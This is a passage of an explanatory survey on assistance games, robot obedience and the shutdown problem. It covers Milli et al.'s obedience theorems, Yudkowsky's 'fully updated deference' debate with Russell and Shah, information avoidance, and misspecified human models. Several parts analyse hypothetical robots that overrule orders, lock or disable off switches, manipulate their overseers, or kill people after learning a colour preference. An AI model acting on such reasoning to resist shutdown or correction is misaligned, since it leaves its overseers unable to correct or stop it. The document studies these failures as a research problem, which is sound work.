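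In the first round, Robbie gives everyone a window seat, whatever they ask for. This is right 90% of the time, while the passengers' own requests are right 80% of the time, so A is 1. But the passengers who prefer the window gain 2 on average, and those who prefer the aisle lose 8. If a passenger asks for the aisle twice in a row, Robbie gives her the aisle seat the second time. Theorem 1 holds here, even though a passenger who prefers the aisle and asks for it gets the wrong seat in the first round.

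### Which orders the robot obeys in the end

The best robot obeys every order if and only if the human is rational (Theorem 3). If she is rational, each order rules out every θ under which another action would have been better. Her latest order is best under every remaining θ, and therefore best on average, so the robot obeys.

The proof in the other direction depends on learning. If the human sometimes errs, a robot whose prior includes her true preferences will learn them over time and can then earn extra reward by correcting her errors. A robot that always obeyed would earn no extra reward, so it would not be the best robot. The theorem concerns the whole series of rounds, though, and in any single round the best robot may well obey a human who makes mistakes.

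According to Theorem 2, any robot that acts on its estimate of θ will approach the largest possible A, provided the estimate converges on the truth. This maximum is the average gap between the best action and the one the human orders. The robot's obedience approaches the probability that her order is optimal, because in the long run the robot takes the best action whatever she orders.

The published proof assumes that the estimate eventually equals θ exactly, which does not happen if the weights can take any value. The conclusion about A still holds, because the reward a robot loses by acting on a slightly wrong estimate is at most the size of the error multiplied by the distance between the features of the action it takes and those of the best action. This bound shrinks to zero as the estimate improves.

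The more mistakes a human makes, the more a robot can gain by correcting them, but the less it learns from each order about what she wants. Suppose Robbie now books a seat for Harriet every week and starts with no idea whether she prefers the window or the aisle. Its best policy is to book whichever she has asked for more often, counting the current request. If she asks for the window twice and then the aisle, it books the window. The table compares the results when Harriet names the wrong seat 20% of the time and 40% of the time.

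| Week | A, if 20% of orders are wrong | Obedience | A, if 40% of orders are wrong | Obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 3 | 1.0 | 84% | 0.5 | 76% |
| 11 | 1.9 | 80% | 1.5 | 65% |
| 51 | 2.0 | 80% | 3.3 | 60% |
| Limit | 2 | 80% | 4 | 60% |

In week 11 Robbie overrules the more error-prone Harriet about a third of the time, but still gains less from her than from the more careful Harriet. Some of those refusals are mistakes, because Robbie has not yet learned which seat she likes. By the end of the year it gains considerably more from the error-prone Harriet.

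### The benefit of the doubt on the first order

Calculating the average estimate exactly can take a great deal of computation in a complex setting, so designers often use an approximation. One option is the *maximum likelihood estimate*, the θ that makes the human's orders so far most probable, ignoring any prior. Another is the *maximum a posteriori estimate*, the most probable θ once the prior is included. Theorem 2 applies to both if they converge to the true θ, but designers also care how the robot behaves before it has learned much.

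No robot of this kind will carry out an order unless some θ would make the ordered action the best one. Milli and colleagues illustrate this with three actions, whose two features are (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The third action is best if the two weights in θ add up to a positive number, and the first is best if they add up to a negative number. The second action never beats both of the others, so the robot never follows an order to take it, however often the human repeats the order.

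The paper omits one exception. If the two weights cancel exactly, all three actions are worth 0, so the middle one ties for best. When the robot's only evidence is a single order for the middle action, the maximum likelihood estimate produces this tie, and the robot's choice depends on how it breaks ties. Any further evidence that tips the estimate either way rules out the middle action.

Theorem 4 shows that a robot using maximum likelihood follows the first order whenever some θ makes the ordered action strictly best. Scaling up all the weights in such a θ represents a human who cares more about getting the best action, so the probability of her actual order approaches 1. Because a larger multiple always fits the order better, no estimate is the most likely unless the designer caps the size of the weights. With a generous cap, the best estimate gives her order a probability above one half.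 That makes it the most probable order, which under this model is also the best action, so the robot obeys.

The same argument applies to later orders. As long as a single θ could make all of the human's orders so far strictly best, a robot using maximum likelihood with a large enough cap will obey the latest one. It starts to overrule her only after no single set of preferences could explain all her orders.

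This guarantee no longer holds if the robot uses a prior. The authors omit their counterexamples for lack of space, but the case of the new passenger who asked for an aisle seat also serves as a counterexample. Robbie's prior in favour of the window outweighed her request. If Robbie had used maximum likelihood, it would have ignored the prior and given her the aisle.

A robot that uses the most probable θ can even disobey a first order that the best robot would follow. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a passenger slightly prefers the window, by 1, and a 20% chance that she strongly prefers the aisle, by 10. If β is 2 and she asks for the aisle, the probabilities become 60% and 40%. The most probable θ still favours the window, so the robot books the window. The average estimate favours the aisle by 3.4, because the wrong seat would be much worse for her if she prefers the aisle.

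The maximum likelihood robot therefore obeys any first order that some robot of this kind would obey. Milli and colleagues say this gives people "the benefit of the doubt" and consider it a good property for an approximation. The drawback is that Robbie's passengers would, on average, get a better first seat if Robbie used the prior.

### The simulations

The researchers simulated a maximum likelihood robot with 10 actions, 10 features and a β of 2. They drew the human's ten weights from a standard normal distribution at the start of each run, and drew new features for each action from the same distribution every round. On average, the best of the ten actions is worth about 4.7 and a random one is worth 0.

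Milli and colleagues plotted A and obedience over time. The robot earned more than a blindly obedient one, and A rose to its largest possible value. As the robot learned, it became less obedient, until it followed only optimal orders. When they varied β, A reached a higher level for noisier humans but took longer to get there, as in the train example. They have published a notebook that reproduces every experiment.

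The curves confirm the theorems and show that an approximation that takes little computation can achieve the predicted gains. The curves are weak evidence about real people, because the simulated human makes exactly the kind of mistakes that the robot expects. In particular, her errors are independent from one round to the next. A real person who misunderstands what an action does may order it every time, and the robot would treat each repetition as further evidence that she wants it.

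### Should robots decide for themselves?

Milli and her co-authors conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves which orders to follow, but should err on the side of obedience until then. The first conclusion follows from the theorems if the robot's model is right. A blindly obedient robot can never do better than the person giving the orders, and the more mistakes she makes, the more value the robot loses by obeying her.

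Caution makes sense because the robot's model will almost certainly be wrong somewhere, and a robot whose model leaves out something the human cares about can do worse than one that obeys blindly. Caution also loses little in this setting. A robot could obey every order for its first hundred rounds, then start deciding for itself, and it would still approach the maximum A.

This advice is sensible, but nothing in the model determines when the "meantime" should end. A robot with a correct model becomes more reliable with every order it hears, but a robot with a wrong model also becomes more confident, so we can't tell which kind of robot we have by counting rounds. Maximum likelihood offers only limited protection in the meantime, because its guarantee ends once the human's orders conflict, and people who make mistakes soon give conflicting orders.

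A robot could also have more options than obeying or overruling. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) describes a procedure, modeled on guide dogs, for machines that sometimes refuse commands. The machine compares a command, and the plan behind it, with standing goals such as keeping its handler safe. If they conflict, it can suggest another plan or ask for clarification, and it overrides the command only if necessary. In Milli's setting, Robbie can only book one seat or the other, but with this procedure it could ask "You usually take the window; are you sure?" before booking the other seat.

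Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, argue that a machine should give reasons for refusing, and that people should sometimes be able to override it. In their scheme, a user who accepts liability can overrule a refusal meant to protect her, but not one that protects bystanders. They are not entirely consistent, since they also deny her the choice where obeying would cause her direct and serious harm. Still, their scheme distinguishes an override from an order, whereas a robot that simply maximises reward in Milli's setting treats the human's insistence as one more noisy order.

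The reasons for refusal also differ. Milli's robot disobeys only when it believes that disobeying would leave the human better off by her own standards, so it would help her send fraudulent emails if she really wanted to. Slavkovik and colleagues include refusals on legal and moral grounds, which a robot that served only her preferences would not make.

### Obeying orders and accepting shutdown

A robot can refuse many orders and still accept shutdown. Neither the five conditions of the shutdown problem nor the shorter list in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* requires an agent to follow ordinary orders, so an agent that refused to fetch coffee could meet all of these conditions. An agent might also fetch coffee whenever anyone asked and still disable its off switch.

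Several recent works distinguish the two in a similar way. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a corrigible agent defers to people with legitimate authority, while a "submissive" one follows any instruction, even a malicious one. The AI company Anthropic makes a related distinction in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how it wants its model Claude to behave. The chapter *Being Broadly Safe* explains that accepting oversight means not actively undermining the appropriate people when they act as a check on the system, for instance when they tell it to stop. It "does not mean blind obedience", even towards Anthropic.

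The boundary is less sharp if an agent's only goal is to remain correctable. In an example from *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025), a person tells such an agent to draw cats. The agent takes the order as correcting its mistake of not drawing cats, so it obeys. When the person tells it to kick a puppy, it asks why. The agent obeys ordinary orders because it accepts correction, but it doesn't carry out every order at once.

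Shutdown also needs a stricter measure of obedience. Milli measures obedience as a probability averaged over all orders, so a robot could score 99% and fail only when someone tells it to stop. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define obedience for shutdown requests alone and require the agent to shut down with probability 1 whenever the human asks, including requests she would not normally make. They study this single instruction because a system that has shut down is unlikely to resist further correction, and because they think solving this case is probably key to handling instructions in general.

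A strict rule is easier to defend for shutdown than for orders in general. If stopping is harmless, a mistaken order to stop only prevents the good the robot would have done, while a mistaken order to act can cause damage of any size. But stopping can also do harm. Carey and Everitt give the example of a system that runs an electricity network, which could be dangerous to switch off abruptly.

A robot that treats "stop" as just another order may come to ignore it almost entirely. Suppose we added doing nothing, worth 0, to the ten actions in the simulations. Each of the ten is as likely to be worth more than 0 as less, so doing nothing would be the best choice only when all ten were harmful, about once in 1,024 rounds. A noisily rational human with a β of 2 would order it by mistake in a few rounds out of every hundred. A robot that had learned her preferences would therefore overrule nearly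 every order to do nothing. She would be better off if the robot's model was correct, but a robot with a wrong model would dismiss her attempts to stop it for the same reason.

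## When the robot gains nothing from asking

A robot in Milli's setting overrules more of its owner's mistakes as it learns what she wants. Something similar can happen in the off-switch game. The robot defers because the human's answer might improve its decision, but it may stop expecting any improvement while she still wants a working off switch. It may have learned all it can from her, or found another way to learn what she wants. Some robots would refuse the information even if it were free.

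### Why uncertainty runs out

As in the lightning example, uncertainty alone does not make a robot defer. The LessWrong post *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* argues that deference depends on how much the robot expects to learn, and measures this by how far the robot's beliefs will move, on average, over the next few steps.

If the human's preferences are fixed, the amount the robot expects to learn from her next answer must shrink towards zero as they play more rounds. Suppose the robot starts with 1,024 possible utility functions, all equally likely. Ten perfectly chosen yes-or-no questions would identify the right one, so everything she ever does can supply at most ten answers' worth of information on average. The expected information can reach zero while several candidates remain, if she would behave the same way under each of them. If her preferences change, the robot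 has something to learn from her again, but it can often learn this by watching her, without obeying her.

### The problem of fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a co-author of *Corrigibility*, turned this into an objection to assistance games that he calls the problem of fully updated deference. The blogger Scott Alexander explains it with a toy example in his Astral Codex Ten post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). (CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley.) A robot thinks people are equally likely to want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch. The robot concludes that blue paperclips were wrong.

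To illustrate the case for deference, suppose the right product is worth 100 and the wrong one nothing. The robot can expect 50 from guessing between the two remaining theories, and making half of each is also worth 50. If people left to themselves would achieve 60 by the robot's standard, it does better to let them switch it off. With 1,000 theories left, a guess would be worth only 0.1, so the robot would accept shutdown even if it thought people were very bad at getting what they wanted.

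But the robot can also stay on, find out which product people want, and then make it. If finding out lowers the value by 5, this plan is worth 95, 35 more than shutting down. In Alexander's version, a robot wants to make paperclips in people's favourite colour. People tell it that it should shut down, because otherwise it will never be sure of the colour. The robot asks what their favourite colour is. They say red, so it kills them all and makes red paperclips.

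The general argument has six premises:

1. The robot's goal depends on something about people that it does not yet know, and their behaviour is evidence about it.
2. The robot can gather this evidence while it stays on, whether or not it obeys anyone.
3. Once it has the evidence, it will pursue the goal better than people would without it.
4. When no further evidence is worth the cost, it will average over any remaining uncertainty and act as if it had a fixed goal.
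5. It can foresee all this, so it has a reason to resist shutdown before it has finished learning.
6. The goal it arrives at is far from what people want.

The first five premises imply that the robot resists shutdown, and the sixth makes that resistance a disaster. Dropping the first premise doesn't help, because if people's behaviour were no evidence about the robot's goal, a press of the switch would be no more informative about it than a lightning strike, and the robot would have no reason to defer.

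The third premise is more open to question. After a shutdown, people could repair the robot and start it again, so shutting it down would seldom leave them working alone. A robot with the right goal might expect its repaired successor to do almost as well, so it would expect to lose little by shutting down. A robot with the wrong goal would expect the repair to change that goal, which would be a large loss by its own standard. The prospect of repair therefore makes shutdown more attractive mainly to robots that already have the right goal.

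A robot could also accept shutdown because it distrusted its own learning. In the example, if a wrong conclusion is worth nothing, the robot would accept shutdown when it expected to be right less than 65% of the time. But a robot that could predict its own mistakes would normally correct for them. It is hard to see how to design a robot that coherently believes it will still be wrong after taking everything into account, including that belief.

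### Russell's reply

The objection matters because Russell's claims extend to very capable machines. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* restates the three principles of his book *Human Compatible* and calls the machine's uncertainty crucial to building provably beneficial systems "of arbitrary intelligence". Alexander sent his article to both men and printed their replies.

Russell thought the paperclip example misrepresented the proposal. He said a robot in an assistance game should begin with a weak prior that rules out very little, and converge gradually. While it can still learn, it will choose cautious actions and ask permission. It could become certain that people want paperclips only if someone had assigned every other goal zero probability. Yudkowsky answered that the robot doesn't have to be certain. It stops exploring when the expected benefit of more evidence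 no longer justifies gathering it, and it can predict when that will happen. He expects that by then, any learning rule people now know how to write down would have settled on an average far from human values.

Russell also argued that the off-switch game already covers the extra option. Staying on to observe is itself an action, so the robot should propose it and let people decide, unless it already knows what they will say. He also asked what the issue is if observing is certain to be harmless.

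The robot plans to observe and then act, but people want to stop it from acting. Let U be the value of the whole plan compared with shutting down. In the example above, U is 35 under both remaining theories, so the robot sees no chance that the plan will do harm. Δ is therefore at most zero, as it is for any robot certain that its action is good, and it equals −35ε if the human errs with probability ε. If she presses the switch, the robot can only conclude that she has made a mistake.

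Russell's answer therefore works only if the robot, even after learning all it can, still gives enough weight to the possibility that its plan will end badly. Alexander similarly concludes that Russell is right unless the robot can end up with a wrong model of human preferences that can't be corrected, in which case Yudkowsky is right.

Russell added that a small error might not matter. If the robot's final goal gives people 99.9% of the value they could have had, they are probably still far better off than they would be through their own efforts. This is true, but it assumes the outcome is nearly right, and Yudkowsky doubts that anyone knows a rule that would get that close.

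Alexander had written that a robot which infers preferences only moves the problem up a level, since someone must still write the rules of inference. Russell objected that, by this argument, all of computer science would be worthless. Nobody can guess the square root of a trillion-digit number, but people can write an algorithm that finds it and prove that the algorithm works. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves, and that looking for one is progress. But he said it is not progress on shutdown, because a robot with a slightly wrong rule would not let anyone edit the rule.

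### Refusing shutdown with the right values and with the wrong ones

*Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022) records a conversation from November 2021 in which both speakers agree that a robot in an assistance game would eventually refuse shutdown. Rohin Shah, who had worked on assistance games at Russell's centre, did not see why this should be alarming. He argued that by the time the robot stopped accepting corrections, it should have learned what people wanted. A wrong prior or a wrong model of human behaviour could prevent that, but he regarded those as separate concerns.

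Yudkowsky granted that a robot with a perfect prior could safely refuse to shut down, because it would be doing what people truly wanted. A comment under *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* calls such a robot "aligned but not corrigible". But Yudkowsky thinks nobody has such a prior or is going to find one, and people want an off switch because they may have got the prior wrong. They need the switch only if the robot has settled on the wrong values, and such a robot will not let them use it.

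The two robots may also be hard to tell apart early on. Yudkowsky's example is a weak robot that grabs the hand of a person about to fall off a cliff. If its only choice is whether to rescue the person, almost any goal it might have learned from people would favour the rescue. When the robot has more power and more options, the same goal might favour something that people would hate. He compares this with human evolution, in which a taste for certain foods led people to eat healthily until ice cream existed.

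Nate Soares, who joined the discussion, listed three reasons why a young, weak AI system might accept correction. It might be corrigible, it might be pursuing good ends and find the correction useful, or it might be pursuing some other end and judge that accepting the correction is safer than risking a shutdown. Only a corrigible system would still accept correction when it was old and strong. So even if a weak system passes many tests, the results give little evidence about which reason explains its behavior.

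By the next day Shah had separated two purposes he had previously conflated. He agreed that assistance games do not help with surviving a failure, but maintained that they help, at least in principle, with finding out what is good. Such a robot asks relevant questions, avoids irreversible steps while it is unsure, and sticks to actions that look good on any theory. Richard Ngo, another participant, replied that the same could be said of AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, because it sends out scouts to learn how to win and plays safe until it knows. Shah agreed that uncertainty about the reward is equivalent to uncertainty about a fact about the human, and said he had proved this himself. The equivalence explains why the robot's humility is temporary. Its goal was always to satisfy whatever preferences the human has, and it was unsure only of a fact it needed to do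 so.

People's answers can still be useful to a robot that knows what they value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot might know the human's utility function exactly but lack a key fact that she has, and so choose an action she knows to be disastrous. Robbie might know Harriet's taste in hotels perfectly but not know that the one it chose flooded last night. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, similarly allows for mistakes in carrying out a goal. An agent sees human override purely as a drawback only if it expects an override neither to teach it anything about the goal nor to correct its own errors. If it expects either benefit, it has some reason to keep the override.

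Clark also gives a reason to worry about the supposedly harmless case. A robot whose goal is human welfare will not kill the people it serves, but it may still gain by preventing anyone from using the switch, for example by manipulating the people who hold it. If 1,000 people oversee the robot on behalf of eight billion, and the robot adds up everyone's welfare, the overseers count for one part in eight million of the total. Even serious harm to them would barely lower that total. The argument depends on the harm stopping with the overseers and on the robot seeing no benefit in being overseen. It would also fail if the robot had learned that most people want humans to stay in control, so "the right values" must include that wish as well as welfare.

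### Learning from another source

The robot may also have sources of information about U other than the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a robot could disable the switch and learn from those sources instead. This can happen even when the human's answers are quite reliable.

Robbie's first hotel booking, for example, could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to Harriet. Suppose her answer is wrong 5% of the time, and Robbie can also search her old messages, which give the wrong impression 2% of the time. The two kinds of error are independent, and neither error rate depends on the stakes.

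| Robbie's choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Book at once | 10.00 |
| Ask Harriet and abide by her answer | 16.70 |
| Read the messages and decide alone | 17.48 |
| Read the messages, hear Harriet's answer, then decide alone | 17.48 |

Robbie reads the messages and doesn't ask. The incentive to defer, Δ, is still 6.7, but Δ compares asking only with booking at once and switching off. Once the robot has a fourth option, such as reading the messages, a positive Δ no longer means it will defer. Asking Harriet after reading the messages wouldn't change Robbie's decision, because Robbie would follow the messages whenever her answer disagreed with them.

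Reading the messages also lowers the error rate Robbie will tolerate from Harriet. Before reading them, it would have deferred to her even if she were wrong 30% of the time. If the messages suggest that she would like the hotel, the limit falls to 0.9%, and if they suggest that she wouldn't, it falls to 4.4%. Her actual error rate of 5% is above both limits, so Robbie never asks. If she might press the switch while Robbie is still reading, it has a reason to lock the switch first.

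Robbie would ask Harriet if searching the messages reduced the payoff by more than 0.78, so a designer could restore deference by making other sources harder to use or unreliable. But an assistant is more useful when it knows its owner's habits, and assistance games are meant to let the robot learn from everything people do. In Shah and Yudkowsky, Soares describes an extreme case where a robot destructively scans a person's brain over her protests and then consults the scan. Her colleagues' objections would make no difference, because the robot would already have a better source. Soares thinks a corrigible robot would take her protest as a sign that its way of inferring her preferences might be flawed.

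### Good's theorem and robots that avoid information

So far the robot has wanted the information and has only questioned whether to get it from the human. Good's theorem explains why it wants the information. Suppose an agent can choose among several actions and may first observe some piece of evidence *e*, which has probability p(*e*). Write E[*f*] for the expected utility of an action *f* now, and E[*f* | *e*] for its expected utility after the agent has seen *e*. The theorem states that

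Σ p(*e*) × max E[*f* | *e*] ≥ max E[*f*]

where the sum runs over everything the agent might observe, and each maximum is over the available actions. To prove it, take the action that looks best now. Its expected utility now is the average of its expected utilities after each possible observation. An agent that looks first can still choose that action whatever it sees, so it can't expect to do worse. If some observation would make another action better, it expects to do strictly better.

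The proof requires that looking is free, meaning that it changes neither the agent's options nor its utilities. Neth points out that a robot's proposal might change what Harriet wants, and that a robot could gain by making her preferences easier to satisfy. Neth also describes three kinds of agent that may refuse free information because they do not maximise expected utility or cannot be sure of updating by the standard rule (conditionalization).

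**Risk-weighted utility.** The philosopher Lara Buchak defends decision rules that give extra weight to the worst outcomes. One such rule starts with the value of the worst outcome, then adds each step up to a better outcome, multiplied by the square of the chance of doing at least that well. Suppose a booking is equally likely to be worth 40 or −40, and Harriet's answer is right 75% of the time. A robot that maximizes expected value would ask and expect to gain 10. For the risk-weighted robot, booking only if she says yes is worth −3.75, because her yes might be misleading. Switching off is worth 0, so it switches itself off without asking. If it heard a yes, it would value the booking at 5 and go ahead, so it has a reason to avoid hearing her answer.

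When only two outcomes are possible, this sort of caution can make a robot switch itself off when an ordinary robot would have asked, but it never makes a robot bypass a human to whom an ordinary robot would defer. A robot that switches itself off is a nuisance, but it is much less dangerous than one that disables its switch.

**Imprecise probabilities.** A robot with too little evidence for an exact probability might use a range, and judge each option by the least favourable probability in that range. Suppose Robbie thinks a hotel booking is equally likely to be worth 60, if Harriet likes the hotel, or −40, if she doesn't. The expected value of booking is then 10. Harriet will answer with one of two code words, and Robbie has no idea which means yes and which means no. Whichever word it hears, the probability that she likes the hotel could now be anything from 0 to 1. In the least favourable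 case she certainly dislikes it, so Robbie would not book and would get 0. By its own rule, Robbie does better to book without hearing her answer, for an expected value of 10.

A robot may also suspect that it will draw the wrong conclusion from what it hears. Neth expects this because exact conditionalization is computationally intractable in general, so real systems will at best approximate it, and because any physical system can malfunction. Any chance of updating incorrectly, however small, makes it rational to refuse free information in some situation.

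One response is to build only robots that maximise expected utility with precise probabilities. Neth replies that many people are sensitive to risk and ambiguity and may want machines that share this attitude, so ruling such machines out has a drawback. This restriction also wouldn't remove a robot's doubt about its own updating.

These cases weaken the original theorem less than they may seem to. If Harriet never errs and Robbie must abide by her answer, deferring gives U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative. Neither booking nor switching off can beat that for any value of U. A robot can therefore see that deferring is safe without any particular attitude to risk, exact probabilities or skill at updating. Risk-weighting and imprecise probabilities cause trouble only when her answers are unreliable or unclear, and doubt about updating does so only when the robot keeps the final decision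 for itself.

### Listening is different from abiding

When Harriet's answers can mislead, the more optimistic Robbie would rather hear her answer and then decide for itself than abide by it. Doubt about its own updating has the opposite effect. The table compares the two cases for the booking worth between −10 and 90, which is worth 40 on average if Robbie doesn't ask.

| Source of error | Listen, then decide | Abide by the answer |
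|---|---|---|
| None | 40.50 | 40.50 |
| Harriet's answer misleads 2% of the time | 40.00 | 39.68 |
| Robbie draws the opposite conclusion 2% of the time | 39.68 | 40.50 |

If Robbie is the one who errs, it does best to commit in advance to following the human's answer. It prefers not hearing the answer to hearing it and then deciding alone.

A robot can therefore readily consult people and still refuse to let them stop it. Alexander's paperclip robot, for example, asked a question about colour and acted on the answer.

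## Robots with a wrong model of the human

Harriet's answers help Robbie only if Robbie knows how they relate to what she wants. Robbie has known this exactly in the examples so far, but no real robot will have such a good model of its owner. A flawed model can make a robot confident of something false, and its owner's attempts to correct the robot may then have little effect.

### Irrational people and misread people

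A commenter on the forum post *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* distinguishes human irrationality from the robot's mistakes about it. The commenter thinks things are "mostly fine" with an irrational human, as long as the robot knows exactly how she is irrational and its prior covers her real preferences. Problems arise when the robot's model of her irrationality or its prior is wrong.

Suppose Harriet prefers the window but mixes up the seat letters, so she asks for the aisle eight times out of ten. If Robbie knows about the mix-up, each request for the aisle is good evidence that she wants the window. If Robbie instead believes that she names the right seat 80% of the time, each request for the aisle multiplies the odds that she prefers it by four, and each request for the window divides them by four. After eight requests for the aisle and two for the window, Robbie thinks the odds are 4,096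 to 1 in favour of the wrong seat. Further requests will, on average, make it more confident. If she notices the problem and insists on the window, Robbie counts this as just one more request for the window, and the odds fall only to 1,024 to 1.

A co-author of the post gives a similar example in the comments. If an AI system is convinced that its user loves vanilla ice cream and the user asks for chocolate, the system may conclude that the user is embarrassed to admit liking something so plain. Pressing the off switch can fail in the same way, because a robot that already has an explanation for the press will not be persuaded by it.

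By contrast, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that a robot can learn more from an irrational person than from a rational one, if it understands the irrational person. In their example of a driver merging into a lane, a rational driver might stay in the lane whether or not she likes speed, but a short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake, which reveals her preference.

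The researchers simulated eight kinds of irrationality in 20 small random environments, each with 64 possible reward functions. For every kind except a distorted sense of gains and losses, some degree of irrationality let a robot with the right model learn more than it could from a rational human. But a robot that treated an irrational human as merely noisy could do worse than if it had ignored her behaviour and kept its prior. A robot that knew the kind of irrationality but not its exact strength still did better than one that assumed noise.

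Chan and colleagues measured only how well the robot learned, so their result is not direct evidence about deference. However, a robot that learns faster also sooner reaches the point where it has no reason to ask the human.

### Misjudging how noisy the human is

The mildest error is to have the right kind of model with the wrong β. Milli and colleagues prove that this error doesn't change the behavior of a robot that uses maximum likelihood (Theorem 5). Under their model, the probability of an order depends on the human's weights θ only through θ/β. If the robot's β is twice the true value, its estimate of every weight also doubles. This doubles the estimated value of every action, so the robot still chooses the same one.

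Until her orders conflict, a robot with a generous cap on the weights simply obeys her, whatever β it assumes.

A Bayesian robot is more sensitive, because its prior does not rescale. In the earlier example, nine in ten new train passengers prefer the window, and passengers name the wrong seat 20% of the time. The table shows how many times in a row a passenger must ask for the aisle before Robbie books it.

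| Error rate Robbie assumes | Bayesian robot | Maximum likelihood robot |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 1 |
| 20% (correct) | 2 | 1 |
| 40% | 6 | 1 |

Milli and her co-authors take this as a reason to prefer maximum likelihood even when computing power is not a constraint. They also suggest that it helps explain why maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning works well in simple settings. This popular method amounts to maximum likelihood with β fixed at 1.

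This robustness doesn't carry over to the off switch. A maximum likelihood robot acts on a single best guess, and such a robot never deferred in the simulations by Benavoli and colleagues. For a robot that tracks its uncertainty, β matters a great deal. In the earlier example of an action worth 10 or −10, a robot that believes β is 5 when it is 4 bypasses a human who would have improved its decision. Underrating her judgement is therefore more dangerous than overrating it. A robot that overrates it defers too often and loses some value, but she can still switch it off.

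Theorem 5 also applies only when β is wrong by the same factor throughout. If Harriet is careful about hotels but careless about trains, and Robbie assumes one β for both, its estimates no longer all scale by the same factor and its choices can change.

### Missing and surplus features

Errors in the robot's model of what the human cares about do more damage. Milli and her co-authors simulated a human who cared about ten features and gave a maximum likelihood robot a model with fewer or more than ten. When features were missing, the robot obeyed less than it would have with the correct model. Its autonomy advantage, A, could become negative, meaning the human would have been better off with a robot that obeyed blindly.

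A smaller case shows why. Suppose Robbie must choose each week between two hotels whose differences in price and quietness are independent and follow the same bell curve. Harriet cares about both equally and never errs, but Robbie's model contains only price. Robbie learns that she tends to choose the cheaper hotel, so it books that one every week and treats her other choices as noise. It overrules one in four of her orders. Her gain over picking a hotel at random is about 71% of what she would get from a robot that always obeyed.

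Surplus features had the opposite effect. The robot obeyed more than it would have with the correct model, and A stayed positive and still rose to its maximum. With more weights to adjust, the robot can go longer before no set of weights explains all the human's orders, so it keeps obeying for longer. It can also learn in time that the irrelevant weights are close to zero, but it can never learn a weight that its model omits.

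Milli and her co-authors conclude that designers should err towards a more complex model. That is good advice, but an extra feature helps only if people care about it, and a designer who never thought of quietness could add many features and still leave it out.

### A trial period of obedience

Designers won't always know what they have left out of the robot's model, so Milli and colleagues propose a way for the robot to find out whether something is missing. The robot obeys every order for a trial period, which lasted ten orders in their experiment. For each order, it also works out whether it would have obeyed if that order had been its first. If it would have obeyed nearly all of them, it starts to act on its own estimate. If not, it concludes that its model is probably missing something and continues to obey.

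The check works because a maximum likelihood robot obeys any first order that would be best under some set of weights. A robot with the right features will therefore obey nearly every first order, so if it often disobeys them, its features may be wrong. In the simulations, the check raised A for robots with missing features and left it unchanged for robots with all the features. The check does not suit a Bayesian robot, because its prior may give it a good reason to disobey a first order.

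A geometric argument shows that the check can detect large omissions but miss small ones. In the simulations, each order picks one of ten actions with randomly drawn features. If the robot sees only two features, on average only five or six of the ten actions are best under some set of weights, so the robot is very likely to fail the check. If it sees nine of the ten features, every action is best under some set of weights, so it always passes. Missing one feature does little harm if all ten matter about equally, but the missing feature could be the one that matters most.

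The check also tests only for missing features. It would not detect Harriet's mix-up over the seat letters, because each of her requests by itself is consistent with preferring the aisle.

### People who may or may not be teaching

A robot can also misjudge whether a person is trying to teach it. Assistance games reward humans for choosing informative actions, as in the paperclip example, and reward robots for expecting them to do so. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, study what happens if the robot assumes the human is teaching it when the human isn't.

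They call a person *literal* if she simply pursues her goal and *pedagogic* if she chooses actions that show the robot what the goal is. A literal robot assumes the person is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes she is pedagogic. In their example, a robot watches someone cross a park and has to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show the robot that it is allowed.

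Suppose the robot thinks grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden, and then sees her take the pavement. A literal robot lowers the probability that grass is allowed from one half to one third. A pedagogic robot lowers it to zero, because a teacher would have walked on the grass if it were allowed. If she was only walking to work, the pedagogic robot has become certain on very weak evidence, and a certain robot has nothing to gain from asking. If she was teaching, the literal robot stays too unsure, so it still has a reason to defer.

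Milli and Dragan prove that the pedagogic robot's mistake is never the less costly one in any game where human and robot share a payoff. The pairs rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties possible:

1. pedagogic robot, pedagogic human
2. literal robot, pedagogic human
3. literal robot, literal human
4. pedagogic robot, literal human

The proof compares each pair with the next one in the ranking. The pedagogic robot is by definition the best reply to a pedagogic human, so the two together do at least as well as a pedagogic human with a literal robot. A pedagogic human improves on a literal one when she faces a literal robot, so that pair does at least as well as a literal human with a literal robot. The literal robot is the best reply to a literal human, so a literal human with a pedagogic robot comes last.

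They then tested the robots on data from an earlier experiment, in which 60 people moved through a grid towards a goal. Each of the three tile colours could be safe or dangerous, which gave eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned money only for their own moves, and others also earned it for how well a learner did after watching them. Even with people who were trying to teach, the literal robot inferred the reward function at least as accurately as the pedagogic robot, although the difference for this group was not statistically significant.

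Part of the reason is that people vary. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of the people asked to teach, while the literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the others. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that 70% share of teachers, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This variation explains only some of the gap, so people must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody identified.

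Milli and Dragan show that replacing a robot's model of people with one that predicts them better can make its inferences about their preferences worse. In their counterexample, one model makes a set of nine observations four times as probable as another model does, but gives the true hidden preferences a probability of 12.5%, while the other gives them 14.8%. (They print the second figure with a wrong exponent, which would reverse the result.) A model can gain accuracy by predicting details of behaviour that have no bearing on what the person wants. Designers therefore can't assume that a robot that predicts its owner's behaviour well also infers her preferences well.

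### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

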